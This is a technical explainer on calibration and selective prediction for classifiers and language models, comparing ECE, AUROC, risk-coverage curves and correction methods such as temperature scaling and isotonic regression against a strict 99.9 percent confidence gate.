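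Sources disagree somewhat about whether overconfidence or underconfidence is worse. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found strong language models underconfident on questions whose answers they couldn't know, and considers this preferable to overconfidence in most uses. Cattelan and Silva reach nearly the opposite conclusion for image classifiers. Networks that gave very high confidences tended to rank correct answers above wrong ones more reliably, while those that ranked poorly tended to give lower, more evenly spread confidences. They suspect that training methods that soften the labels cause the poor ranking.

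The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of setting the threshold. If an operator fixes the threshold at 0.999 in advance, low confidence leads only to extra reviews. If the operator chooses it from labelled cases, only the ranking of answers matters, so a uniform shift in confidence makes no difference. Underconfidence is then harmful to the extent that the model also ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

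### Other uses of the same probability

When a system uses a single confidence threshold chosen from labelled cases, the scores only need to rank answers well. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of clinical classification, therefore goes too far for this case when it calls well-calibrated confidence a core requirement for accepting some answers and deferring others. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) similarly notes that under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But systems usually use confidence for other purposes too, and those require the number itself to be right.

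Overconfidence matters more when a system combines several answers. Suppose an automated refund requires four correct answers, each with a confidence of 0.999. If these confidences are accurate, all four answers are correct at least 99.6 percent of the time. If each answer is instead correct 97 percent of the time, like Model A's accepted answers, and the errors are independent, all four are correct only 88.5 percent of the time. The confidences would imply about one failure in 250 refunds, but more than one in nine would fail.

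Some of a model's confidences are inconsistent with each other. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option could be correct, so the four numbers should have added up to 100 percent. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, the total was between roughly 198 and 315 percent, depending on how the experimenters obtained the confidence. When a user had supplied the answers, it was lower, between 135 and 243 percent. Dividing each number by the total would bring the sum to 100 percent without making the individual confidences correct.

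A calibrated model can also be used when costs vary from case to case. If a review costs $1 and a wrong payment loses the whole amount, Chow's threshold is 0.9 for a payment of $10 and 0.99999 for one of $100,000. The same calibrated model can be used at both thresholds. Testing a model only at 0.999 doesn't establish its reliability at either, so the operator would need new labelled cases for each. Changing the threshold is harder still if the penalty for errors is part of the training. According to He and colleagues, a language model trained with one fixed penalty generally has to be retrained or replaced when the consequences of an error change.

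People also use the number to decide how carefully to check an answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested how well current models read charts and tables in images.

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 84.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini stated almost the same confidence, but Gemini made 16 errors and GPT-5.6 Sol made 3. Someone who saw "98 percent" beside each answer would have had no reason to check Gemini's more carefully. Fable 5 was exactly as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same person might have checked many of its correct answers because its stated confidence was lower. The test had only 34 questions, each in three variants, and we can't tell from averages how accurate any of the models would be above a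 strict confidence threshold.

Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, focuses mainly on professionals who sign off on a model's work, such as fund managers and military lawyers. Because they, rather than the model, are answerable for a wrong answer, he argues that they should rely on a record that traces each claim to its supporting document instead of on stated confidence. Such a record helps only if the person has time to read it, so it suits deferred cases better than answers that a system acts on alone.

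### When accuracy matters more

If a system uses every answer, as automatic captioning of live video does, there are no accepted and deferred groups to compare. For such a system, Model A is the better choice no matter how unreliable its confidence scores are, because it makes 500 errors and Model B makes 1,000.

Accuracy can matter more even where deferral is possible. Using the accepted answers from the first table and a cost of $1 per review, A is cheaper than B if an error costs less than about $19. At $10 per error, A costs $3,700 and B costs $6,020, because B's extra reviews cost more than the errors they prevent.

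Accurate models also tend to score better on some measures of calibration, but higher accuracy can improve these scores by itself. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that calibration error fell as the accuracy of language models rose, and attributes this mainly to the higher accuracy, not to confidences that match it better. *ConfidenceBench* found a better Brier score for the larger model in each generation, but the Brier score rewards accuracy directly. The trend also isn't universal, since Galil and colleagues found that larger, more accurate versions were better calibrated in some families of image networks and worse in others.

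The best evidence for choosing the more accurate model comes from Cattelan and Silva, who tried to repair the confidence of 84 ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. Their most effective method takes the raw scores that a network gives to the classes, subtracts the mean, divides by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the new confidence. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune the method's one adjustable setting. Some 58 of the 84 networks improved considerably. After the repair, the networks ranked in almost the same order by selective performance as by accuracy.

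Before the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't reach a selective error of 2 percent at any coverage. Afterwards it reached 2 percent while accepting 55.3 percent of the images, compared with 36.2 percent for the less accurate ViT-B/32-SAM. This reversed the ordering that Galil and colleagues had found, so rejecting EfficientNet-V2-XL because of its original confidence would have been a mistake.

However, an error limit of 2 percent is much looser than the gate's 0.1 percent, and a few badly ranked errors that hardly matter at the looser limit can make a model fail the gate. The repaired score also isn't a probability, so it can select answers but can't serve the other uses above. The repair works because it changes the order of the answers. Corrections that only rescale confidence keep the same order, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*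 (2026) notes that any correction that preserves the order leaves selective accuracy unchanged at a given coverage. Whether recalibration could get Model A through the gate therefore depends on how many correct answers rank above its 270 accepted errors.

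## Is good calibration enough to pass?

Suppose Model A gave all 9,000 of its accepted answers the same confidence. Calibrating the model would lower that confidence to 0.97, because 3 percent of those answers are wrong. With the threshold still at 0.999, the system would then accept none of them. The errors would no longer get through, but reviewers would have to check every answer.

In the extreme case, a model gives every answer the same confidence, like the earlier example with 0.88. If its confidence is always 0.9 and it is right 90 percent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the system can only accept every answer, with one in ten wrong, or accept none. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6.

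Calibration ensures only that accepted answers are as accurate as their confidence implies. To pass with useful coverage, a model must also give very high confidence to a good share of its answers. It can do this and stay calibrated only if its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

### Ranking and AUROC

The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a constant confidence scores 0.5, the same as chance.

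The three models below are perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 9,000 of 10,000 answers. Model B is the one from the previous section, with confidences that match its accuracy.

| | Confidence | AUROC | Lowest selective error | Coverage at the 99.9% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.9995 on 4,000 answers, 0.834 on 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.05% | 40% |
| Model D | 0.9 on all 10,000 | 0.50 | 10% | 0% |
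| Model E | 0.998 on 9,020 answers, 0 on 980 | 0.99 | 0.22% | 0% |

Model E has an almost perfect AUROC but fails because 20 of its 1,000 errors have the same confidence as its correct answers, and the target allows only 9. Model B has a mediocre AUROC because most of its answers are in one large group that mixes right and wrong, but it passes because its top 4,000 answers contain only two errors.

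A short calculation shows why AUROC is a poor guide here. Let e be the model's overall error rate, T the share of its correct answers that the system accepts, and F the share of its wrong answers that the system accepts. Then

selective error = eF / (eF + (1 − e)T)

and this is at most 0.001 when

T / F ≥ 999 × e / (1 − e)

For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 111, so the system has to accept correct answers at 111 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Model B's ratio is 222, and Model E's is only 50.

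The receiver operating characteristic curve plots T against F for every possible threshold. Since T can't exceed 1, a system that meets the target can accept at most 1/111 of the wrong answers, or 0.9 percent. The rest of the curve accounts for nearly all of the area under it but doesn't affect the gate.

A low AUROC is still a warning sign. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for language models answering factual questions and found that AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25 percent. Cutting the error rate to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. The loss was about 28 percent at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher. By the formula above, a model with a 25 percent error rate must accept correct answers at about six times the rate of wrong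 ones to meet a 5 percent limit, and at 333 times the rate to meet a 0.1 percent limit.

Yona and colleagues would rather the model express its doubt in words than withhold the answer, so that a reader can treat the answer as a hypothesis. That may help a human reader, but a system that acts without review still has to accept the answer or defer.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective error against the coverage at each confidence threshold, from highest to lowest. The table from *ShiftGuard* in the first section gives five points on such a curve. A model can meet the target if its selective error is at or below 0.1 percent at some useful coverage.

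*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares this curve with the best possible one for a model of the same accuracy. A perfect ranking places every correct answer above every wrong one, so the selective error stays at zero until coverage equals accuracy. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* was right on 92.9 percent of its images, so a perfect ranking would have produced no errors up to that coverage. With its actual ranking, the classifier already had a selective error of 0.16 percent at 50 percent coverage.

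Several things can cause such a shortfall. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible model would sometimes get them wrong. The model may be too simple for the task, or it may rank its answers badly. Rabanser and Papernot also count sampling noise, imperfect training and distribution shift. They tested corrections on three networks that sort small images into 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by a single number, consistently lowered the ECE but hardly changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because it changes how the answers are ranked.

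People often summarize a risk-coverage curve by the area under it, but this can also mislead. Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL beat ViT-B/32-SAM on both this area and accuracy, even though it was the worse choice for a strict error limit. They recommend using the coverage at the required error rate instead.

### When a miscalibrated score works

Calibration isn't strictly necessary for passing the gate either, because a threshold chosen from labelled cases depends only on how the model ranks its answers. If you halve all of Model B's confidences, its two levels become about 0.4998 and 0.417, and its ECE rises from zero to 0.45. But the ranking doesn't change, so a threshold of 0.49 accepts the same 4,000 answers, including the same two errors.

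This works for any strictly increasing function h, meaning one that always turns a higher score into a higher score:

c ≥ t exactly when h(c) ≥ h(t)

The system therefore accepts the same answers as long as the threshold moves with the scores. AUROC, the risk-coverage curve and areas under the curve don't change. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes this for two area-under-the-curve measures.

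Researchers often choose thresholds for uncorrected scores in this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) tested three methods of choosing a threshold from 1,000 labelled ImageNet images, using the network's highest class probability as the score and aiming for 90 percent accuracy on accepted images. One method's accuracy was just below the target and another's was slightly above it. The third method, which guarantees the target with high probability, was much more cautious. None of the methods requires calibrated scores, but a 90 percent target allows a hundred times as many errors as a 99.9 percent one.

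Recalibrating a confidence score with a strictly increasing function doesn't make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that language models state in words with a separately calibrated score. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, while the calibrated score had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75. A strictly increasing correction could lower the ECE of the stated confidence, but its AUROC would remain close to chance.

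The word "strictly" matters because if a correction gives every answer between 0.99 and 1 the same confidence, the system can't pick out the best ones and has to accept or defer them all together. Rabanser and Papernot advise against correcting confidence in bins for this reason. They also point out that temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are three or more classes, because the new confidence depends on how the model divided the remaining probability. This can improve the ranking, but only slightly.

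An operator who relies on order alone gives up the other uses of confidence described in the previous section, such as weighing costs and combining answers. The operator also can't use the halved score to estimate the number of errors. If a calibrated model's 400,000 accepted answers have an average confidence of 0.9995, the operator can work out, without labelling any, that about 200 of them should be wrong.

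A threshold of 0.49 also doesn't carry over to another task head, a retrained model or a stricter target. Each needs new labelled cases.

### The risk floor

No threshold can reach the target if errors are too common even among the highest-scoring answers. Model E's error rate, for example, can't get below 0.22 percent, and the target allows only 0.1 percent. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of limit a risk floor. A risk floor is only meaningful at a useful coverage, because on a small test even a poor model may get its top few answers right.

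Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) showed in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that a small image network gave overlapping confidences to its right and wrong answers. They blamed the usual practice of taking the highest class probability as the confidence, which tends to be high even when the answer is wrong. The probability the network gave the true class separated right answers from wrong ones much better. If that probability is above one half, the answer must be correct, because no other class can have a higher one, and in a ten-class problem the answer must be wrong if it is below one tenth.

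Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the probability the model assigns to it. The guarantees apply only to the actual probability, so an answer can still be wrong when the estimate is above one half.

Phillips and colleagues studied the problem in four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA (medicine). One of their scores, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question ten times. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong. Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers had zero entropy, including wrong ones, so no entropy threshold could separate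 those wrong answers from the correct ones that also had zero entropy.

To address this, they added a correctness probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. They set error targets from 5 to 30 percent, chose a threshold for each target on about 150 questions, and measured the actual error rate on about 150 others. For Ministral on BioASQ, the entropy-based scores couldn't get below 15 percent error at a useful coverage, and the actual error rates were well above the strict targets. Adding the probe brought the actual error rates closer to the targets. For a score based on the probability of the generated words, the average gap fell from 18.7 to 7.0 percentage points.

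The results for semantic entropy, the best single score on average, are less clear. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Model and questions | AUROC, entropy alone | AUROC, with probe | Average gap, entropy alone | Average gap, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.863 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.910 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.785 | 21.5 | 5.7 |
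| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.823 | 0.796 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 0.737 | 0.702 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 0.717 | 0.722 | 19.7 | 38.9 |
| Gemma, BioASQ | 0.777 | 0.761 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Ministral, BioASQ | 0.811 | 0.791 | 7.1 | 6.1 |

In five of these eight cases, AUROC improved while the gap grew, or the reverse. Across all three scores and all three collections, the probe narrowed the gap in 21 of 36 comparisons and widened it in 13. Phillips and colleagues' conclusion that the probe generally helps is fair, but the probe is far from dependable.

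Some of the large gaps may reflect caution rather than accepted errors. When a system accepted no answers at a target, the paper used the model's overall error rate to calculate the gap. Qwen got about 60 percent of the BioASQ questions wrong, so its gap of 38.9 points suggests that it accepted no answers at most of the targets. With so few test questions, many of the smaller differences could also be due to chance. The strictest target, 5 percent, is still fifty times looser than one in a thousand.

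A risk floor can sometimes be removed by changing only how the model's confidence is calculated, as Cattelan and Silva did for EfficientNet-V2-XL. If the floor comes from ambiguous inputs, a new confidence score can remove it only by identifying those inputs so that they can be deferred.

### When better calibration makes decisions worse

Some methods improve calibration during training by discouraging high confidence. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that two of them, label smoothing (training on softened labels) and mixup (training on blends of two images), reduced the overall ECE but also lowered the confidence of correct answers. Correct and wrong answers then overlapped more in confidence, which made errors harder to detect. In response, *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that calibration can help to detect errors in certain tasks with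 a suitable technique. The first paper also found that calibration and error detection can improve together, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. The gate's performance depends on how a method changes the ranking of answers by confidence.

Early-exit networks have extra classifiers partway through and stop computing as soon as one gives an answer with high enough confidence. The 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration* reports cases in which miscalibrated networks outperformed calibrated ones.

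In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) calibrated the classifiers in an image network, then made one copy of the network overconfident and another underconfident. The overconfident copy had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the calibrated network but a better trade-off between accuracy and computation.

Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibration doesn't account for what a network would gain by continuing to compute. If no later classifier will get an image right, the network should stop at once, but a calibrated classifier gives such an image low confidence, so the computation continues. They therefore trained small networks to predict whether stopping is the right choice, either because the current answer is correct or because no later one will be. With a quarter of the full computation, accuracy was 71.4 percent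 without correction (expected calibration error, or ECE, 0.21), 71.9 percent after calibration (ECE 0.02) and 73.3 percent with these predictors (ECE 0.15).

So calibration helped a little, but a much less calibrated score helped more. This advantage of overconfidence doesn't carry over to a confidence gate. An early-exit network loses no accuracy by giving a wrong answer early if its later answer would also have been wrong. A gate has to defer those cases, because a person or a stronger model might get them right.

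### Rejecting cases with unreliable confidence

A system can also defer a case because its confidence is unreliable, whether that confidence is high or low. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) trained a second network to do this using the model's output and several measures of how unusual the case is. They trained it on deliberately altered data, such as distorted images, so that it would learn which cases tend to have misleading confidences. The aim is to make confidences calibrated on the accepted cases, so that 30 percent of those with a predicted risk of 0.3 turn out positive.

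One test used a model that predicts from a chest scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. Accepting only the most confident predictions kept mainly patients with a very low risk and left out a disproportionate number of those who later developed cancer. The second network kept a more representative mix. Across this and two image-recognition tasks, it reduced calibration error among accepted cases by 18 to 25 percent compared with standard methods. On distorted ImageNet images, however, its accepted answers were the best calibrated but not the most accurate.

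A doctor can use a reliable estimate of 30 percent risk, so it makes sense to accept that case. A 99.9 percent gate would defer it, because the answer "no cancer" would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The system could combine the two filters by first deferring cases whose confidence is unreliable, then accepting the rest only at 0.999 or above. If the first filter worked perfectly, the proof that calibration limits selective error would apply to the remaining cases, but a reduction of 18 to 25 percent in calibration error is far from perfect.

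### What should the gate test?

A perfectly calibrated model can have zero coverage, as Model D does. The argument for having the gate test calibration is that a calibrated score works at every threshold, so the operator can use the same score to tighten the target, allow for errors being more serious in some cases, or combine several answers. However, the guarantee depends on calibration among the answers above the threshold, to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The only way to check this is to count the errors among those answers, which is already a test of the selective error.

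Ranking matters because it limits what any threshold can achieve. Engineers can move a threshold or rescale a score fairly easily, but fixing a bad ranking may require a new score or a new model, so it makes sense to compare candidate models on ranking before choosing a threshold. AUROC is the wrong measure for this comparison when the gate is strict, since it scores Model E far above Model B. Yona and colleagues advise against relying on either ECE or AUROC and recommend plotting the whole trade-off between errors and useful answers. This curve is a better basis for comparing models, but a release decision still depends on one point on it.

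The argument for testing selective error directly is that the requirement is a limit on selective error. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a procedure that works with any uncertainty score, calibrated or not. It uses labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. If the score ranks answers poorly, the procedure accepts few or none.

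A direct test has weaknesses too. A system that passes at one threshold may fail at another, and the average error rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high. Yona and colleagues object to comparing models at a single operating point, because a developer can claim fewer errors by making the model decline more often. These are good reasons to report coverage and test important groups separately, but they don't make calibration or AUROC a better release condition. Release should depend on the direct test, with a minimum coverage as part of the condition. Calibration needs its own test if anyone will use the confidence as a probability.

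The other measures also help show why a system failed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates three easily confused operations: learning a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a release threshold. If a system fails at a threshold of 0.999 but its risk-coverage curve falls below 0.1 percent at a useful coverage, its developers can recalibrate the score or move the threshold, then test again on new cases. If the curve never gets that low, neither change will help, and they need a better model or a score that ranks the answers differently.

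## Where does a confidence score come from, and how is it corrected?

A confidence score can come from the probabilities a model computes while answering, its own statement of how sure it is, a comparison of several answers, or a second model trained to predict errors. These sources require very different amounts of computation. Some also produce only a few distinct values near 1, so they can't single out the answers that are right 99.9 percent of the time.

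### Softmax and token probabilities

A classifier gives each possible class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the usual confidence score. It requires no extra computation because the network already produces it. With two classes, it depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 4.6 gives a confidence of 0.99, 6.9 gives 0.999 and 9.2 gives 0.9999. If a network's logits are 50 percent too large, answers that are wrong one time in a hundred get a confidence of 0.999 instead of 0.99.

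Unfamiliar inputs don't reliably lower the score. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, note that softmax outputs tend to stay overconfident far from the training data. Rounding can also distort the score. The number format bfloat16, common in large models, has no value between about 0.996 and 1, so a system that stores confidences in it rounds 0.999 to 1.

A language model writes its answer in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, developers usually average the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Both methods use probabilities the model has already computed, but developers need access to them. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) could use them for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

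Token probabilities are much less useful when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. The final answer had a probability above 0.99 in 95 to 99.9 percent of the responses, although the models were right on only 67 to 82 percent of test questions.

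To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92 to 100 percent of cases and again gave it a probability close to 1. The probability of the answer token seems to measure how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not whether the reasoning is sound.

### Confidence stated in words or numbers

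Asking a model how sure it is takes only a few extra tokens and works even when the operator has no access to the model's internals. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that the stated scores cluster on a few high values. They collected ten responses per question from each of three models, and fewer than 5 percent stated a confidence below 0.5. The scores were much the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

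The finest scale that Wang and colleagues tested goes up in steps of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.999 accepts only answers marked 1.00.

Stated confidence can also look calibrated by luck. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that decide which of two responses is better. One judge's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 on an easy benchmark, RewardBench, and 0.263 on a harder one, JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that overconfidence adds little to ECE when nearly every answer is right.

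### Agreement among repeated samples

An operator can instead ask the model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence score. According to Radharapu and colleagues, this usually takes 10 to 20 times as much compute as a single answer.

Agreement is also a coarse measure near 1. If the model has only a 90 percent chance of repeating its answer, ten further samples will still all match it 35 percent of the time. It would take about 3,000 matching samples per question to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is at least 99.9 percent. Even then, the model could be repeating the same mistake, as Qwen did on the trivia questions where all ten of its answers agreed but were wrong.

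*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reduces the computation needed by learning to predict agreement between responses. The method collects as few as two responses to each of many unlabelled questions, records whether they match, and fits a function that estimates the chance of a match from one response. Once the function is fitted, the model answers each new question only once.

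The method's confidence is guaranteed to approach the true rate of agreement, but the error bound shrinks roughly with the sixth root of the number of questions, so making it ten times smaller takes about a million times as many questions. Any gap between agreement and correctness adds to this error. The experiments also provide little evidence about the highest confidence levels, since they used about 600 test questions per dataset in 12 bins. With 50 answers in a bin, a single error changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

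### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose probabilities the system averages. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. The average of five networks can reach 0.999 only if each gives at least 0.995. A single network below that is enough to make the system defer the case, which helps explain why ensembles improved the ranking most in Rabanser and Papernot's tests. However, networks trained on the same data can all be confidently wrong about the same case.

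Averaging also hides the reason for doubt. Heiss and colleagues compare it with asking several doctors, who may all be unsure of the diagnosis or may each be sure of a different one. Their method adjusts these two kinds of doubt separately. If f_m is the list of logits from network m, f̄ is the mean of those lists and M is the number of networks, the corrected probabilities are

p = (1/M) Σ_m softmax( [(1 − a) f̄ + a f_m] / b )

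The constant b makes every network more or less certain, and the constant a increases or decreases the disagreement between them. Both are estimated from labelled cases. On text-classification tasks, five networks corrected this way could beat ensembles of up to 50 networks with a simpler correction. The comparison used log loss and the size of prediction sets, neither of which measures how many errors occur above a strict confidence threshold.

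### A probe or second model that predicts correctness

A trained predictor uses information from the answering model to estimate whether the answer is right. The small head that Alves and Vermeersch built is one example. Such predictors need labelled answers and often access to the model's internal activations, but a small one takes almost no extra compute to run.

Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a judge model's activations, on about 23,000 comparisons. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.025 on questions with objectively correct answers, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.208 for agreement among ten samples. The probe also used about a tenth as much computation as repeated sampling. On RewardBench, an easy benchmark, the probes were often worse than stated confidence because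 their confidence scores were too low.

The probes gave high confidence to fewer answers, and those answers were more accurate, which is a desirable change for a gate. Radharapu and colleagues also weighted each answer by its confidence in their main calibration measure, to emphasise confident answers. But an answer at 0.999 then counts only 11 percent more than one at 0.9, so the measure still can't establish that the most confident answers are well calibrated.

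*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared four sources of confidence on the same answers from a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The model was right on 63 percent of HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. A separately trained version was right on 73 percent of maths problems.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths |
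|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Second language model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Token probability was poorly calibrated but ranked the HotpotQA answers best, while on maths its ranking was close to chance. The second language model was more consistent, but it requires training and running another model as large as the first. These figures are all averages over the full range of confidence.

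### Why training produces overconfidence

Classifiers usually learn by minimising log loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the correct answer rises, even when the classifier already chooses that answer. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.001. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can therefore reduce the loss by pushing the logits further apart. The network then also gives very high confidence to its mistakes on new cases.

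In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that large networks overfitted in their probabilities, so that log loss on new cases could get worse while the error rate did not. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) reports that researchers cite this overfitting as the main reason for miscalibration. But *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) points out that, before large networks, practitioners had long seen overconfidence in logistic regression, a model with one weight per input.

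Reinforcement learning adds a different cause. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning, and the model gains nothing by expressing doubt. Yaldiz and colleagues compared this reward with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct options using log loss. The table shows results for their smallest model on commonsense questions.

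| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.9% | 97.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 7.4% | 75.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 24.4% | 98.1% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which the average confidence can't exceed. It should be close to the actual average for the first and third rows, since those models were overconfident almost throughout. Reinforcement learning thus raised accuracy by six points and lowered the ECE without making the model noticeably less certain. In Yaldiz and colleagues' results, confidence was already extreme before this training and stayed there, although they write that reinforcement learning produces extremely overconfident models. They attribute the lack of change to the sampled responses, almost none of which had a moderate confidence that training could reinforce.

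Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved calibration even though it used log loss, which Guo and colleagues blamed for poor calibration. Log loss rewards calibrated probabilities as long as the model still gets some training examples wrong. Calibration suffers once the model has fitted nearly all of them, but Yaldiz and colleagues trained only briefly, on 500 examples.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

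Developers can also correct the scores after training, using a calibration set of labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The developer runs the model on the calibration set, saves the logits and picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss. A T above 1 lowers confidence. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

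Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to a single score z:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that for two classes, with z as the gap between the logits, temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. It also mentions separate temperatures for each class or range of confidence, which need more data and can overfit.

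Binning divides the answers into groups by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group. Isotonic regression determines the groups from the data. It sorts the answers by confidence and starts with each one as its own group, with a value of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Wherever a group has a higher value than the next group up, it merges the two and averages the values of all their answers, until the group values never fall as confidence rises.

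The table below shows these corrections for an invented two-class head and a calibration set of 10,000 answers. The best temperature is 1.136, and the best Platt values are a = 0.829 and b = 0.143.

| Original confidence | Answers | Errors | Accuracy | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After binning or isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 4,000 | 8 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.998 |
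| 0.99 | 4,000 | 60 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 440 | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.785 | 0.780 |

Temperature scaling cuts the ECE from 0.0068 to 0.0031. But the top 4,000 answers still have a confidence above 0.999 and contain 8 errors, twice the permitted number, because the fit depends mainly on the 500 errors in the lower two groups. A temperature of about 1.48 would correct the top group but make the head clearly underconfident in the middle group. Platt scaling has the same problem here, even though it fits a second parameter.

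Binning gives the top group its true accuracy of 0.998, so a threshold of 0.999 then accepts nothing, as with Model A after calibration.

Isotonic regression is less safe when every answer has a slightly different confidence, as in most real models. Suppose the 8 errors are scattered at random among the top 4,000 answers. On average, about 444 correct answers will then rank above the first error. Isotonic regression puts them in a group of their own and gives them a confidence of exactly 1, although two in a thousand new answers in that range would be wrong. Some answers will get a confidence of 1 whenever the highest-ranked answer in the calibration set is correct. A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary error to each group, which would lower the confidence of these 444 answers to about 0.998.

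### Does temperature scaling keep the order of cases?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions, which is true of the classes within one case. With two classes, it also preserves the order of inputs from least to most uncertain, but with more classes it can change that order, as Rabanser and Papernot pointed out. Heiss and colleagues' statement that standard corrections can't change this order is therefore not always true of temperature scaling.

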